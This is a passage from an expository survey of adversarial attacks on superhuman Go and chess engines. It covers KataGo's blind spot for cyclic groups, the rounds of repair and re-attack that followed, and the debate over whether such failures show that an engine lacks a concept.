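Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written patch that let KataGo pass only when its remaining legal moves were all inside its own unconditionally safe territory. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patched KataGo was only slightly weaker, scoring about 46% against the original.

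But the patch introduced a new weakness. In a standoff called *seki*, whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The patched KataGo sometimes had to play there because it was not allowed to pass. The team discovered this when another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, won by repeatedly setting up such standoffs.

### Capturing a loop

The team repeated the training against the patched KataGo. The resulting *cyclic-adversary* wins by capturing a cyclic group, a closed loop of connected stones.

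One game that the team's Go expert analysed shows how this works. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small, square white group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by ordinary standards, and Black's stones formed a ring around it. From move 74 the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring from outside.

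A surrounded ring can survive by connecting to a safe group, making two eyes, or capturing some of the white stones around it. KataGo had simple ways to save its ring until move 189, and the expert thought a player with only a few months' experience might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

The table gives the main results. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
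|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo, patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo, original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

The third row shows that the patch did not cause the weakness. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits, so even superhuman search gave it almost no protection.

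The results at one million and ten million visits are less precise, with only 50 games each. Their 95% intervals run from about 69% to 91% and from about 58% to 84%, respectively, so the difference could be chance. To finish the games at ten million visits, the team ran KataGo's search in 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken an engine for a given number of visits. A ten-million-visit search can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so few users could rely on it as a defence.

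Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Most of that compute went to KataGo's own search in the later stages of the curriculum. An earlier version, trained with about half as much compute, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### How far search helps

Deeper search corrected many individual mistakes. The expert took ten positions from games won by an earlier version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits. It ranked a winning move first in two at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000. The final mistake in those positions looks like a horizon effect.

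Further training then increased the number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The quickest capture took an average of 6.4 moves from that point in 25 of the adversary's wins against a small search, and 8.4 in 25 wins against ten million visits. The adversary had probably learned to prefer traps that a large search would still miss. The team also chose five positions from the adversary's wins against one million visits and let KataGo search each for a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

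The adversary's search also had limits. In ten games it lost, it always built a loop or a loop with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it, in some cases because its model of KataGo without search gave too little weight to the rescue. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, often with moves it might have played anyway to finish a winning game. KataGo's wins therefore don't show that it had detected the danger.

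The training record links this attack to the older liberty errors. After about 220 million of its 545 million training steps, the adversary was beating a version of KataGo that played without search by leading it to build a large group with few liberties. KataGo often lost by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect two of its own groups. Leela Zero's users had reported this mistake years earlier, and Wu had believed that KataGo's liberty inputs removed it. He was closer to right about KataGo with search, because this early attack hardly ever worked at 4,096 visits. At that stage, only some of the targeted groups were loops. Loops became the usual target from about 270 million steps, and the adversary began to win consistently against larger searches only near the end of training.

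### Why a loop might cause the error

Wang and colleagues report Wu's suggestion that information about a group travels through the network as if going round the loop, and that the network can't detect when it has returned to a point it has already counted. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

The exact counting procedure avoids double counting by marking every point it has seen. On a group that branches like a tree, a network could count correctly without marks if it never sent information back the way it came, because every branch ends. On a loop, the information would still return to its starting point, so two laps around a ring with four liberties would give a count of eight. Small solid blocks of stones also contain loops, but they occur in nearly every game, so training has probably corrected the count for them.

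Double counting may not be the full explanation. KataGo's inputs give the exact number of liberties for any group with three or fewer, and a ring must fall to three shortly before its capture. Yet KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Perhaps the network overrides the correct input. It may also misjudge something besides liberties, such as whether the ring has eyes.

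The evidence that the closed loop itself matters is stronger. Among the small boards, the adversary won only on those at least 12 by 12, which were also the sizes on which it built loops. The paired boards described earlier, one with a closed loop and one with the loop broken, also support this.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal values on such pairs. The values were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the team ran a single looped position through both the network and a later version trained on such positions. As a control, the team changed a stone on a board where the loop was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual.

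This locates a signal in the network that depends on whether the group is a loop. It doesn't show that the signal causes the error, because the team never transferred the values from one board to the other to see whether the evaluation changed to match, as researchers did with the ladder channel in Leela Zero. In the comparison with the later network, the largest difference in each layer, relative to that layer's largest value, also became pronounced in earlier layers, around layer 16 and especially in layers 21 and 22. The unusual channels may therefore only pass on a mistake made in those earlier layers.

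The pairs also don't test whether the network counts the same liberty more than once, since both boards in a pair have the same liberty counts. A more direct test would compare a closed ring with four liberties to an open one with eight. If the network counts each of the closed ring's liberties twice, it should treat the two groups about the same.

### Other engines, human experts and beginners

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat engines at these settings, so a few wins are enough to show that the weakness isn't unique to KataGo. The low win rates are weak evidence that the other engines were safer, because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs.

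A person can adapt the attack to a different opponent. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without computer help. In one game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had placed a small inner group by move 36. By move 95 he had made it attractive for KataGo to close the ring around that group, and by move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210. The hard part for a human is making the capture certain before the engine defends, while holding enough of the rest of the board.

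He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server. With so few games, his true win rate could be as low as about 68%. But he also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the method against several engines, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Nakamura's win over Rybka had been much harder to copy, even for people who watched him play.

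Beginners can beat the adversary. A novice on the team won two games against the cyclic-adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the pass-adversary by an overwhelming margin. The cyclic-adversary then played more than 2,300 games on KGS and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. Its search modelled these opponents as KataGo, which may have lost it some games. Even so, these results rule out the explanation that the team had trained a stronger Go player.

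Timbers and colleagues (2022) had used a similar method against a private copy of AlphaZero. By Wang and colleagues' account, their adversary won 90% of its Go games when AlphaZero used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Nobody has tested that copy against human players, and Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than any human. KataGo is public, so other people could check the later attack.

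### Searching for single positions

Finding positions that an engine misjudges doesn't require an opponent, so the search takes much less computation. Lan and colleagues started from positions in recorded Go games and added one or two stones that didn't affect the result. Most such stones lie inside territory that one player already controls. They call a position adversarial if the extra stones change the engine's evaluation or lead it to a clearly worse move.

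The search used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner to check that the added stones were harmless. The examiner accepted a new position only if its estimate of the winning chances changed by no more than 10 percentage points. An attack counted only if the tested engine's evaluation was wrong by at least 50 points, or if its chosen move reduced its winning chances by that much. There were about 600,000 positions to try per game. The program worked backwards from the end of the game and filtered out hopeless candidates before calling the examiner, which usually made it more than 100 times faster than an exhaustive search.

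The program found a badly wrong evaluation by KataGo's network in every game in the collection. The team also tested KataGo with 50 visits on 19 AlphaGo Zero games and found a wrong evaluation in 58% of them and a bad move in 68%. A game counted if at least one of a very large number of candidates produced a failure, so these percentages don't mean that KataGo misjudges half of the positions with an extra stone.

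Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They agreed that the added stones were meaningless in all of them, quickly in 90% of cases and after longer thought in the rest. They could confirm every bad move that networks chose without search, but only 70% of the bad moves chosen with search, where the mistakes were subtler.

Some of these failures depend more on the recent moves that KataGo's network receives as input than on its understanding of the board. The added stones become part of that move history. Wang and colleagues object that the history then implies that KataGo itself has just chosen a pointless move. Lan and colleagues found that the last move strongly influenced the network's choice. When they averaged the policy over two orders of the same moves, the success rate of attacks with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%.

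The researchers acknowledge that they could not steer an engine into the positions they found. Under the definition used here, the confirmed examples are blind spots at 50 visits, but nobody has shown that those positions are reachable.

In chess, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had no examiner they could trust more than the engine, so they looked for contradictions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, they tested Leela Chess Zero with 400 visits on pairs of positions whose values must agree:

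- a board without pawns or castling, and the same board turned or reflected;
- a position, and the same position with the colours swapped;
- a position with only one legal move, and the position after that move;
- a position, and the position after the move that Leela recommends.

Leela's scores run from −1 to +1. Rotating or mirroring the board changed the score by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 random boards. Swapping the colours changed it that much in less than 0.01% of 400,000 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, the estimate fell to 0% because White could checkmate.

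The team then used a genetic algorithm to look for larger contradictions. It began with 1,000 random boards and measured how much Leela's score changed when each was rotated 180 degrees. It combined and altered the boards with the largest changes, repeated this for up to 20 generations and then started again with new boards. With Leela at 1,600 visits, differences above 0.75 occurred in 0.01% of randomly chosen boards and in 0.08% to 0.2% of those from the genetic algorithm. But many of the evolved boards may be similar to one another, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm found more kinds of failure.

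Stockfish 15.1 was also inconsistent, both with its neural network and with its old hand-written formula. Rotating or reflecting a board changed the result by more than 0.5 in 1.8% of boards with the network and 0.4% with the formula. The team set both versions to match Leela's strength, which meant the formula version searched about 50 times as many positions, so the difference may not come from the evaluators. Neither figure is comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish scores a very likely win as a certain one.

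Looking for contradictions is useful for the random boards because they have eight pieces, one more than the tablebases cover. But it reveals little about what the engine lacks. The only simple rule it tests is that rotating a pawnless board doesn't change the position's value, and Leela's scores before and after rotation agreed to within 0.25 on more than 99% of the boards. The test also gives no method of winning, since an opponent can't rotate the board during a game.

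More recently, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applied three of the same transformations to six language models used as chess evaluators. When a position was rotated 180 degrees, each model's two scores were within three pawns of each other in at most 10.6% of 500 pairs. This is far worse than either engine's result, but the models were not built to play chess. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* used reinforcement learning to produce its slow-to-solve positions, which show where Stockfish needs time rather than where it stays wrong after a long search. Neither project trained an opponent to beat a chess engine from the starting position, although Wang and colleagues had suggested attacks on strong programs in other games as future work.

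### What was new and what people supplied

Wu already knew that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero had trouble with loops. Wang and colleagues did not know this when they trained the adversary, and nobody had shown that an opponent could use the weakness to win consistently. Victim-play found the weakness and a way to reach it from an empty board. It also produced enough games to measure the win rate at different amounts of search. The team could then repeat the procedure on new versions of KataGo. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that after KataGo had trained on such attacks, a later adversary still won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits.

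Because the training did not produce a description of the weakness, the team's expert looked for patterns by eye. He sampled five games against each of four victims at regular intervals during training. He could not identify a consistent strategy in the early wins. Later he recognised the large groups short of liberties, and then the loops.

The team also tried simple scripts inspired by the adversary's play, such as filling the edge of the board or playing in a spiral. The scripts almost never beat the patched KataGo, so copying how the moves looked was not enough to win. Pelrine could reproduce the attack because he understood the purpose of the inner group and the encirclement.

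People also decided which weaknesses were worth finding. The training rewarded any win, and passing was an easy way to get one, so without the patch the adversary would probably have kept winning that way. It found the loops only after the team decided that a win by passing was not enough and blocked it by hand.

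## Whether repairs taught the concept or only more cases

A repair can test what an engine was missing. If the engine has learned the rule that settles a family of positions, it should also handle variants not used in the repair. If it has only learned more examples, a search for new variants should still find one it gets wrong.

Some repairs are better tests than others of whether a network can learn a concept. KataGo's ladder and liberty inputs give the network answers computed by ordinary code, so a drop in errors doesn't show that the network could work them out itself. When developers add positions to the training games, the network has to find the rule on its own. They can also change the network's design, in case the old one made the rule hard to learn.

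### The Flying Dagger opening

The Flying Dagger is a notoriously complicated sequence of opening moves in one corner of the Go board, and early versions of KataGo misplayed it. KataGo's developer fixed this by starting some self-play games from positions in the sequence. Tom Tseng and colleagues report in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that about 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions of various kinds that self-play would seldom reach.

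They also trained a Go engine of their own without those positions. When the 4-dan professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, the engine made mistakes in the corner and never caught up. The project's page *Vision transformer* reports that KataGo's analysis found the main mistakes at moves 34, 36 and 38. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a second game, and the engine won. One loss is weak evidence, and this engine also had a different kind of network. But the result fits the idea that ordinary self-play doesn't fix the weakness until someone adds the positions.

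There is no simple rule for playing the Flying Dagger, and human players also learn it one variation at a time. It always starts from the same few moves in a corner, so a large enough set of positions can cover most of what an opponent will try. The repair gave KataGo the additional cases it needed. A closed loop of stones is much harder to cover case by case because it can appear almost anywhere on the board and in many shapes.

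### Training KataGo on loops

In mid-December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting about 0.08% of self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. He chose the positions by hand from games played by the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained. He also spent several hours adding contrasting versions, in which the same group had a different number of liberties or eyes. These made it harder for the network to succeed by applying a general rule such as "loops are weak".

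Some of the blind spots involved loops of stones. Go players call an eye false if its owner will eventually have to fill it to keep the surrounding stones connected. In a loop, those stones may already be connected the other way round, so an eye that looks false can be real. A network that judged eyes only from the nearest stones could therefore mistake a safe loop for a dead one.

The training worked against the adversary that had prompted it. That adversary had previously won every game when KataGo played without search, but it won 118 of 2,000 such games against a network from May 2023. It won none of 400 games when that network used 1,600 visits.

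The retraining may also have changed something more general. On the one looped position that Wang and colleagues compared, retraining changed the channels at layer 26 in much the same way as breaking the loop did. This would be expected if the network had stopped treating the loop as a special case.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, which took the equivalent of about 1,155 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Against the May 2023 network, the adversary then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits (95% confidence interval about 7% to 33%). It still won by capturing a loop, but now tended to build it in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

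However, the further training reduced the adversary's win rate against the 2022 network from 97.3% to 55.8%. If both networks simply lacked the rule, a loop that beat the repaired one should have worked at least as well against the original. The adversary was no longer training against the original, which may explain the drop. If it doesn't, the drop suggests that each network had its own weak shapes.

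### Later networks and new shapes

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo. By then, Go players online had found more kinds of loop, and the developer had added those to the training too. The share of training games that began from such positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent. The December 2023 network had trained on 3.3 times as much of this data as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network had trained on 4.7 times as much.

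| KataGo network | Training added to the adversary, in GPU-days | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | With a larger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 2,223, from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The adversaries in the last two rows both started from the one Wang and colleagues had retrained. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the December adversary's games to KataGo's training data. That adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3%, faster than the original adversary's had fallen after the first repair. Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 GPU-days to train a replacement adversary.

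At 65,536 visits, the replacement also won 35% of its games against the older December network, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. The weakness it used therefore existed before the February repair, which did not remove it.

The rising win rates in the table don't show that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. Wang and colleagues stopped training theirs early because of a conference deadline. But if each batch of positions had brought KataGo closer to a general rule, the attacks should have become less successful, or at least needed more training.

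The two adversaries built different loops. The December adversary made nearly the same shape inside its loop every time, which suggests that few other shapes still worked reliably. The May 2024 adversary made a much larger, oblong loop. In a sample game at 65,536 visits, KataGo completed the loop on move 198, which made its loss inevitable, and the adversary captured the group on move 233.

### One defence for every loop

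A person can counter all these attacks the same way, by capturing the adversary's group inside the loop before the adversary captures the loop. Tseng and colleagues call this trivial because the inner groups have few liberties and the adversary cannot defend them.

When it is KataGo's turn and the inner group has three liberties, KataGo needs three moves to capture it, and the adversary gets two moves in between. If the adversary needs at least three moves to capture the loop, KataGo captures first. This calculation is the same for a small square loop in the corner and a long one across the centre.

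Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur would make the right decision virtually every time, but their standard assumes that someone who knows how the game will go chooses when the amateur takes over. Without that help, the amateur would also have to notice the danger in time, and the team didn't measure how often amateurs do. The original adversary ranked about 17 kyu on a public server, which suggests that even weak players usually cope without help.

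### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training used very few looped positions, so KataGo may have needed more of them. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training KataGo and an adversary for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 network. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

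KataGo learned each defence quickly. At 256 visits it won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But it rarely reached 100%, although those adversaries played poorly apart from their one trick. The training also made it slightly weaker in normal play, by about 107 Elo at 4,096 visits.

The adversary kept finding new loops, although in three of the rounds it made little progress once KataGo used even 16 visits. After the ninth round, the adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

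The loops changed in size and position, but the group inside them changed most. The first-round adversary kept a small living group there, and the second-round adversary used a very large one. In rounds four to six, the adversary claimed an area first and let KataGo invade it, which cut off part of the area and formed the loop. Later adversaries added *kos*, shapes in which the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The last one used a small diamond. According to Tseng and colleagues, anyone who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat the others.

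The last adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the official December 2023 network, a network it had never trained against. The two versions of KataGo had trained on different loops, through different methods, and still shared a weakness. A missing rule would explain this well, but the two versions also share much of their ordinary training data, so they could have inherited the same accidental gaps.

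The team trained two further adversaries only against the final KataGo from these rounds. One exploited the *bamboo joint*, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of those points, the defender connects on the other. The adversary got KataGo to build several of these joints into a loop, surrounded the loop and then threatened to cut one joint. KataGo made the usual connecting move, which filled one of the group's last liberties and let the adversary capture the loop.

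This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other adversary, which began each game by passing several times, won 91% and 5%. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, changing one KataGo setting defeats the passing adversary, because KataGo as White can then pass in reply and win at once. The researchers expect that training with the changed setting would have produced a different attack.

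### The gift attack

To find another attack on the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on loops. They hoped this would lead to a new kind of attack, and it did. KataGo gave the adversary two stones for no good reason and then could not take one back.

The attack relies on positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Before the gift, KataGo has one stone at the critical spot. It adds a second, and the adversary captures both with a single move. KataGo would normally recapture the stone that took them, but that would recreate the position before the gift, so the move is illegal until something else on the board changes. The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye, which saves a group that was effectively dead.

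In a sample game from *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24. From move 206 on, it offered several such gifts without harm, but one at move 344 let the adversary's group live three moves later. KataGo repeated the mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost.

KataGo's inputs already mark the moves that superko forbids, much as they give the liberty counts of nearly surrounded groups. But the recapture becomes illegal only after the gift and the capture, so the input does not yet mark it as forbidden when KataGo evaluates the gift.

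The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell steeply above 1,024. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo without search but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He suspects that KataGo has to search the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows. The damage also comes only a small, fixed number of moves after the gift. For these reasons, the gift looks more like a horizon effect than the loops do.

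After the developer added positions from these games in February 2024, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. That shows KataGo can resist this adversary, but Tseng and colleagues don't report training a new gift attack against the repaired network, which would be the more important test.

### Changing the network

If convolutional layers cause the trouble with loops, an engine with a different kind of network should avoid it. Tseng and colleagues built one with a *vision transformer*, a transformer that processes the board in small square patches. They trained it from scratch through self-play for 563 GPU-days. At 65,536 visits it played at about the level of the best human professionals. It ranked as high as ninth on the KGS Go server and beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang.

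The transformer engine also misjudged loops. The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional KataGo networks, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine reproduced four of the team's attacks by hand and the one on the transformer was the easiest.

The team also tested the transformer on two 11 by 11 positions that Black was winning. In the position with a closed loop, the engine gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, White's chance fell to 1.7%. With the loop intact, the engine needed 2,048 visits to lower its estimate to 6.5%. Its error therefore depended on the loop, even on a board where information had only a short way to travel. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a slightly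 deeper transformer would help, although they don't rule out a much deeper one.

A small convolutional engine trained in the same way was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer. The researchers consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since an engine that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how loops of stones get captured. Convolution may still make the problem worse, but these results show that the problem can arise without it.

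Ju and colleagues had more success with their mixed network of convolutional and transformer blocks. They took 24 positions with loops from games against the original adversary and played each out 30 times. The adversary beat their convolutional network in 70.44% of these games and the mixed one in 23.91%. Neither network had trained on games against the adversary, so the improvement can't come from memorising its loops.

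But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's repaired networks also did well against the original adversary, then lost to later ones. Both of Ju and colleagues' networks had learned from human games, so the result may not carry over to a network that learns through self-play.

### Costlier and narrower attacks

Some evidence suggests that KataGo's training taught it more than how to handle individual shapes. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work, reports that the new attacks took more computing than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The two new adversaries trained after the nine rounds almost never won at 4,096 visits, unlike the original adversary before the repairs. The December adversary always used the same inner shape, which also suggests that KataGo had fewer weaknesses left to exploit.

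Pelrine's results also fit this. Before the repairs, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. Against the December network at 512 visits, he needed more than 20 attempts to win with the December adversary's loop. He then won with the larger loop on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits, so the difficulty depended heavily on which loop he tried.

The amount of computing the attacks took also doesn't show whether the repairs taught KataGo the concept or only more cases. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the May 2024 adversary, including the training it inherited, took 9% as much computing as training the network it beat. By the same method, the figure for the original adversary was 10%. The newer attack took more computing in absolute terms, but the computing used to train KataGo had grown about as fast.

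Tseng and colleagues think enough examples might eventually make a Go engine secure. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defences only 282, so a way to produce attacks with less compute would allow many more rounds. If KataGo then resisted every new adversary, it would matter little in practice whether it had learned one rule or thousands of cases.

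An adversary's win rate is also weak evidence of how many loops KataGo still misjudges. If KataGo judged 999 of 1,000 kinds of loop correctly, an adversary could win nearly every game with the remaining one. The successful attacks therefore show that KataGo has not fully learned the rule, but it may have learned most of it.

To measure whether KataGo learned the concept or only more cases, researchers could leave a whole class of loops out of training, such as those with large inner groups, and test KataGo on a random sample of them. Each loop would need a closely matched position with the opposite result. The choice of what to leave out matters a great deal. On the Penrose set, AlphaZero scored 88.24% on positions left out at random, but 11.76% when one family was missing from training.

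### Repairs since 2024

A more recent repair improved KataGo's play on large boards. Its official networks "start to behave nonsensically" on boards with 30 or more lines, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, even though the rules of Go are the same at any size and a human player used to 19 lines can play sensibly on 35. A volunteer known as Friday9i spent months training one of these networks further for large boards and released the result in May 2025. The new network wins virtually every game against the official ones at those sizes, but it may still make small mistakes when finishing a game.

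More training again fixed a failure a person would not have had. Testing the new network on board sizes left out of its training would show whether it had learned to play on boards of any size or had only become familiar with larger ones.

The May 2024 network is the latest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so their win rates don't apply directly to the transformer networks that KataGo introduced in July 2026. Those networks are stronger than the team's transformer and come from a project that trains on loops, but the team's engine shows that a transformer alone is not enough to remove the blind spot. Beating the old adversaries would prove little, so a useful test would train a new adversary against the new networks.

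## Does a blind spot prove that a concept is missing?

When KataGo loses a large loop of stones, or Stockfish expects to win a completely blocked position, it is tempting to conclude that the engine has no concept of a liberty or a fortress. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. One simple rule settles every position in a family.
2. The engine makes errors across that family, even with a large search.
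3. An engine that had the rule and applied it would not make those errors.
4. So the engine either lacks the rule or does not apply it.

A blind spot can mean that an engine lacks a concept, or that it has the concept but doesn't use it. A grandmaster who leaves a queen where a pawn can take it still knows how pawns capture. Similarly, a network might encode the fact that a position is blocked but still score the position almost entirely on material.

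Critics often go further and call the engine a bag of heuristics, meaning a large collection of shortcuts with no general rules behind them. That also assumes the engine judges most positions the way it judges the ones where it fails. Blind spots can't support this assumption, because people found them by looking for failures. A general procedure with one fault would also produce errors across a whole family of positions. Wu's suggested explanation for the loops is an example. A network that passes a count along a group of stones would be right about most groups and wrong about groups that form a loop.

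### How strong the premises are

The argument works best for families of positions where it is easy to check whether the rule applies. This was not easy to check in the ending that Mackenzie gave to Fritz 9, so an engine that fails there may have miscalculated rather than lacked the concept.

The second premise is hard to establish from an adversary's wins or from variations of one puzzle, because such failures are seldom independent.

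The argument also requires that an evaluator apply a rule either fully or not at all, but evaluators combine many considerations. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) describes a feature called "winnable" in Stockfish's old formula, which reduced the score in certain endings that are known to be hard to win, such as queen against rook. Suppose an evaluator scores an open position at +9 and a matching position blocked by a wall at +6. The second score is still badly wrong, but the evaluator has taken some account of the wall, so it has part of the concept and gives it too little weight.

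### Rare positions

Zahavy and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's failures to unfamiliar positions and too little exploration, and see no barrier in principle. They say chess is too large for self-play to find the best possible way of playing. Self-play instead produces one of many good ways, depending on the program's memory, computing power and experience, and this may fail in positions that never came up.

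This explains how an engine could come to lack a rule, but it doesn't show that the engine has one. AlphaZero failed to apply what it had learned from other fortresses to the 2017 Penrose family, as one would expect if it had learned separate cases. The objection is stronger against the claim that engines of this kind can't learn the rule at all, because AlphaZero had so few examples to learn from.

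### Small rewards

Training an engine to win games also does little to teach it about positions that seldom decide them. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) measured how much knowledge of some much more common features contributes to playing strength. They retrained the network of Stockfish 15.1 several times, each time leaving out every training position with a certain feature. Each resulting version then played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the data.

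| Positions hidden in training | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The margins of error are three to four points, so the last result is consistent with no loss. Pálsson and Björnsson chose that feature because they expected it to be irrelevant.

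Hiding every position in which only one side had a queen during training lowered playing strength by about 32 points, a difference the stronger side would barely notice in a short match. Fortresses are far rarer, so a network can gain very little in training from evaluating them correctly. The 32-point loss was small partly because the network learned much of the queen's value from other positions, valuing a queen only about half a pawn lower than the regular network did. Search may also have made up for some of the missing knowledge, since the engines looked 14 to 16 half-moves ahead.

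Like rarity, a weak incentive can explain why an engine lacks a rule, but it doesn't show that the engine has the rule. It does weaken the case for calling the whole engine a bag of heuristics, because failing to learn something that hardly affects results is poor evidence about what the engine learned where the rewards were large.

The objection also fits some engines better than others. Stockfish loses few points by misjudging fortresses. But KataGo usually lost the game when it misjudged a loop, so the nine rounds of attack and defence strongly rewarded learning the general rule, and it still lost to new loops.

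### What search supplies

An evaluator doesn't need to detect a capture that the search will find on the next move, so an engine doesn't always miss what its evaluator misses.

Zahavy and colleagues give an example from the second Penrose position, where White has two legal moves, both king moves that draw. Before any search, AlphaZero's value head predicted a win for White after either move. Search corrected this to a draw. In the 2017 position, however, search changed an incorrect prediction of a win into an incorrect prediction of a loss.

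A recent change to Stockfish shows how search can make up for a weak evaluator. The Stockfish team says that version 18, released on 31 January 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146*, 2026), evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions" and credits refinements to the search. One of these, called correction history, adjusts the network's scores based on search results. For example, if the search keeps finding that positions with a certain pawn structure are worth less than the network predicted, the engine can lower its scores for other positions with that structure. It could then evaluate fortresses more accurately even if its network had learned nothing about them. Version 18 also had a new network design, which may account for some of the improvement.

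The best reply is that a blind spot is an error by the whole engine, not just its evaluator. If the error persists after a very large search, neither the evaluator nor the search has supplied what the engine needed to avoid it.

Networks can also replace some search. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared the network in Stockfish 14.1 with the old formula on positions where the two disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The network was better at judging forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the formula could evaluate correctly only with search.

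### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela Chess Zero's network calculates future moves when the engine's search is switched off. The network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess using only its policy head. From 900,000 puzzles, the team kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker Leela network did not.

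In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chose the knight move only because it resembled a familiar pattern around g6, information about h4 should hardly affect its choice. The team tested this with activation patching, as in the study of Leela Zero's ladders. They replaced the network's internal values for one square at a time with those from a slightly changed board.

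Across the puzzles, the square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its values in a middle layer had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The team compared this with the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the destination of the player's first move. Replacing that square's values had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

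The team also found a component that often carried information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe trained on the network's internal values predicted with 92% accuracy where the second move would land, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random settings.

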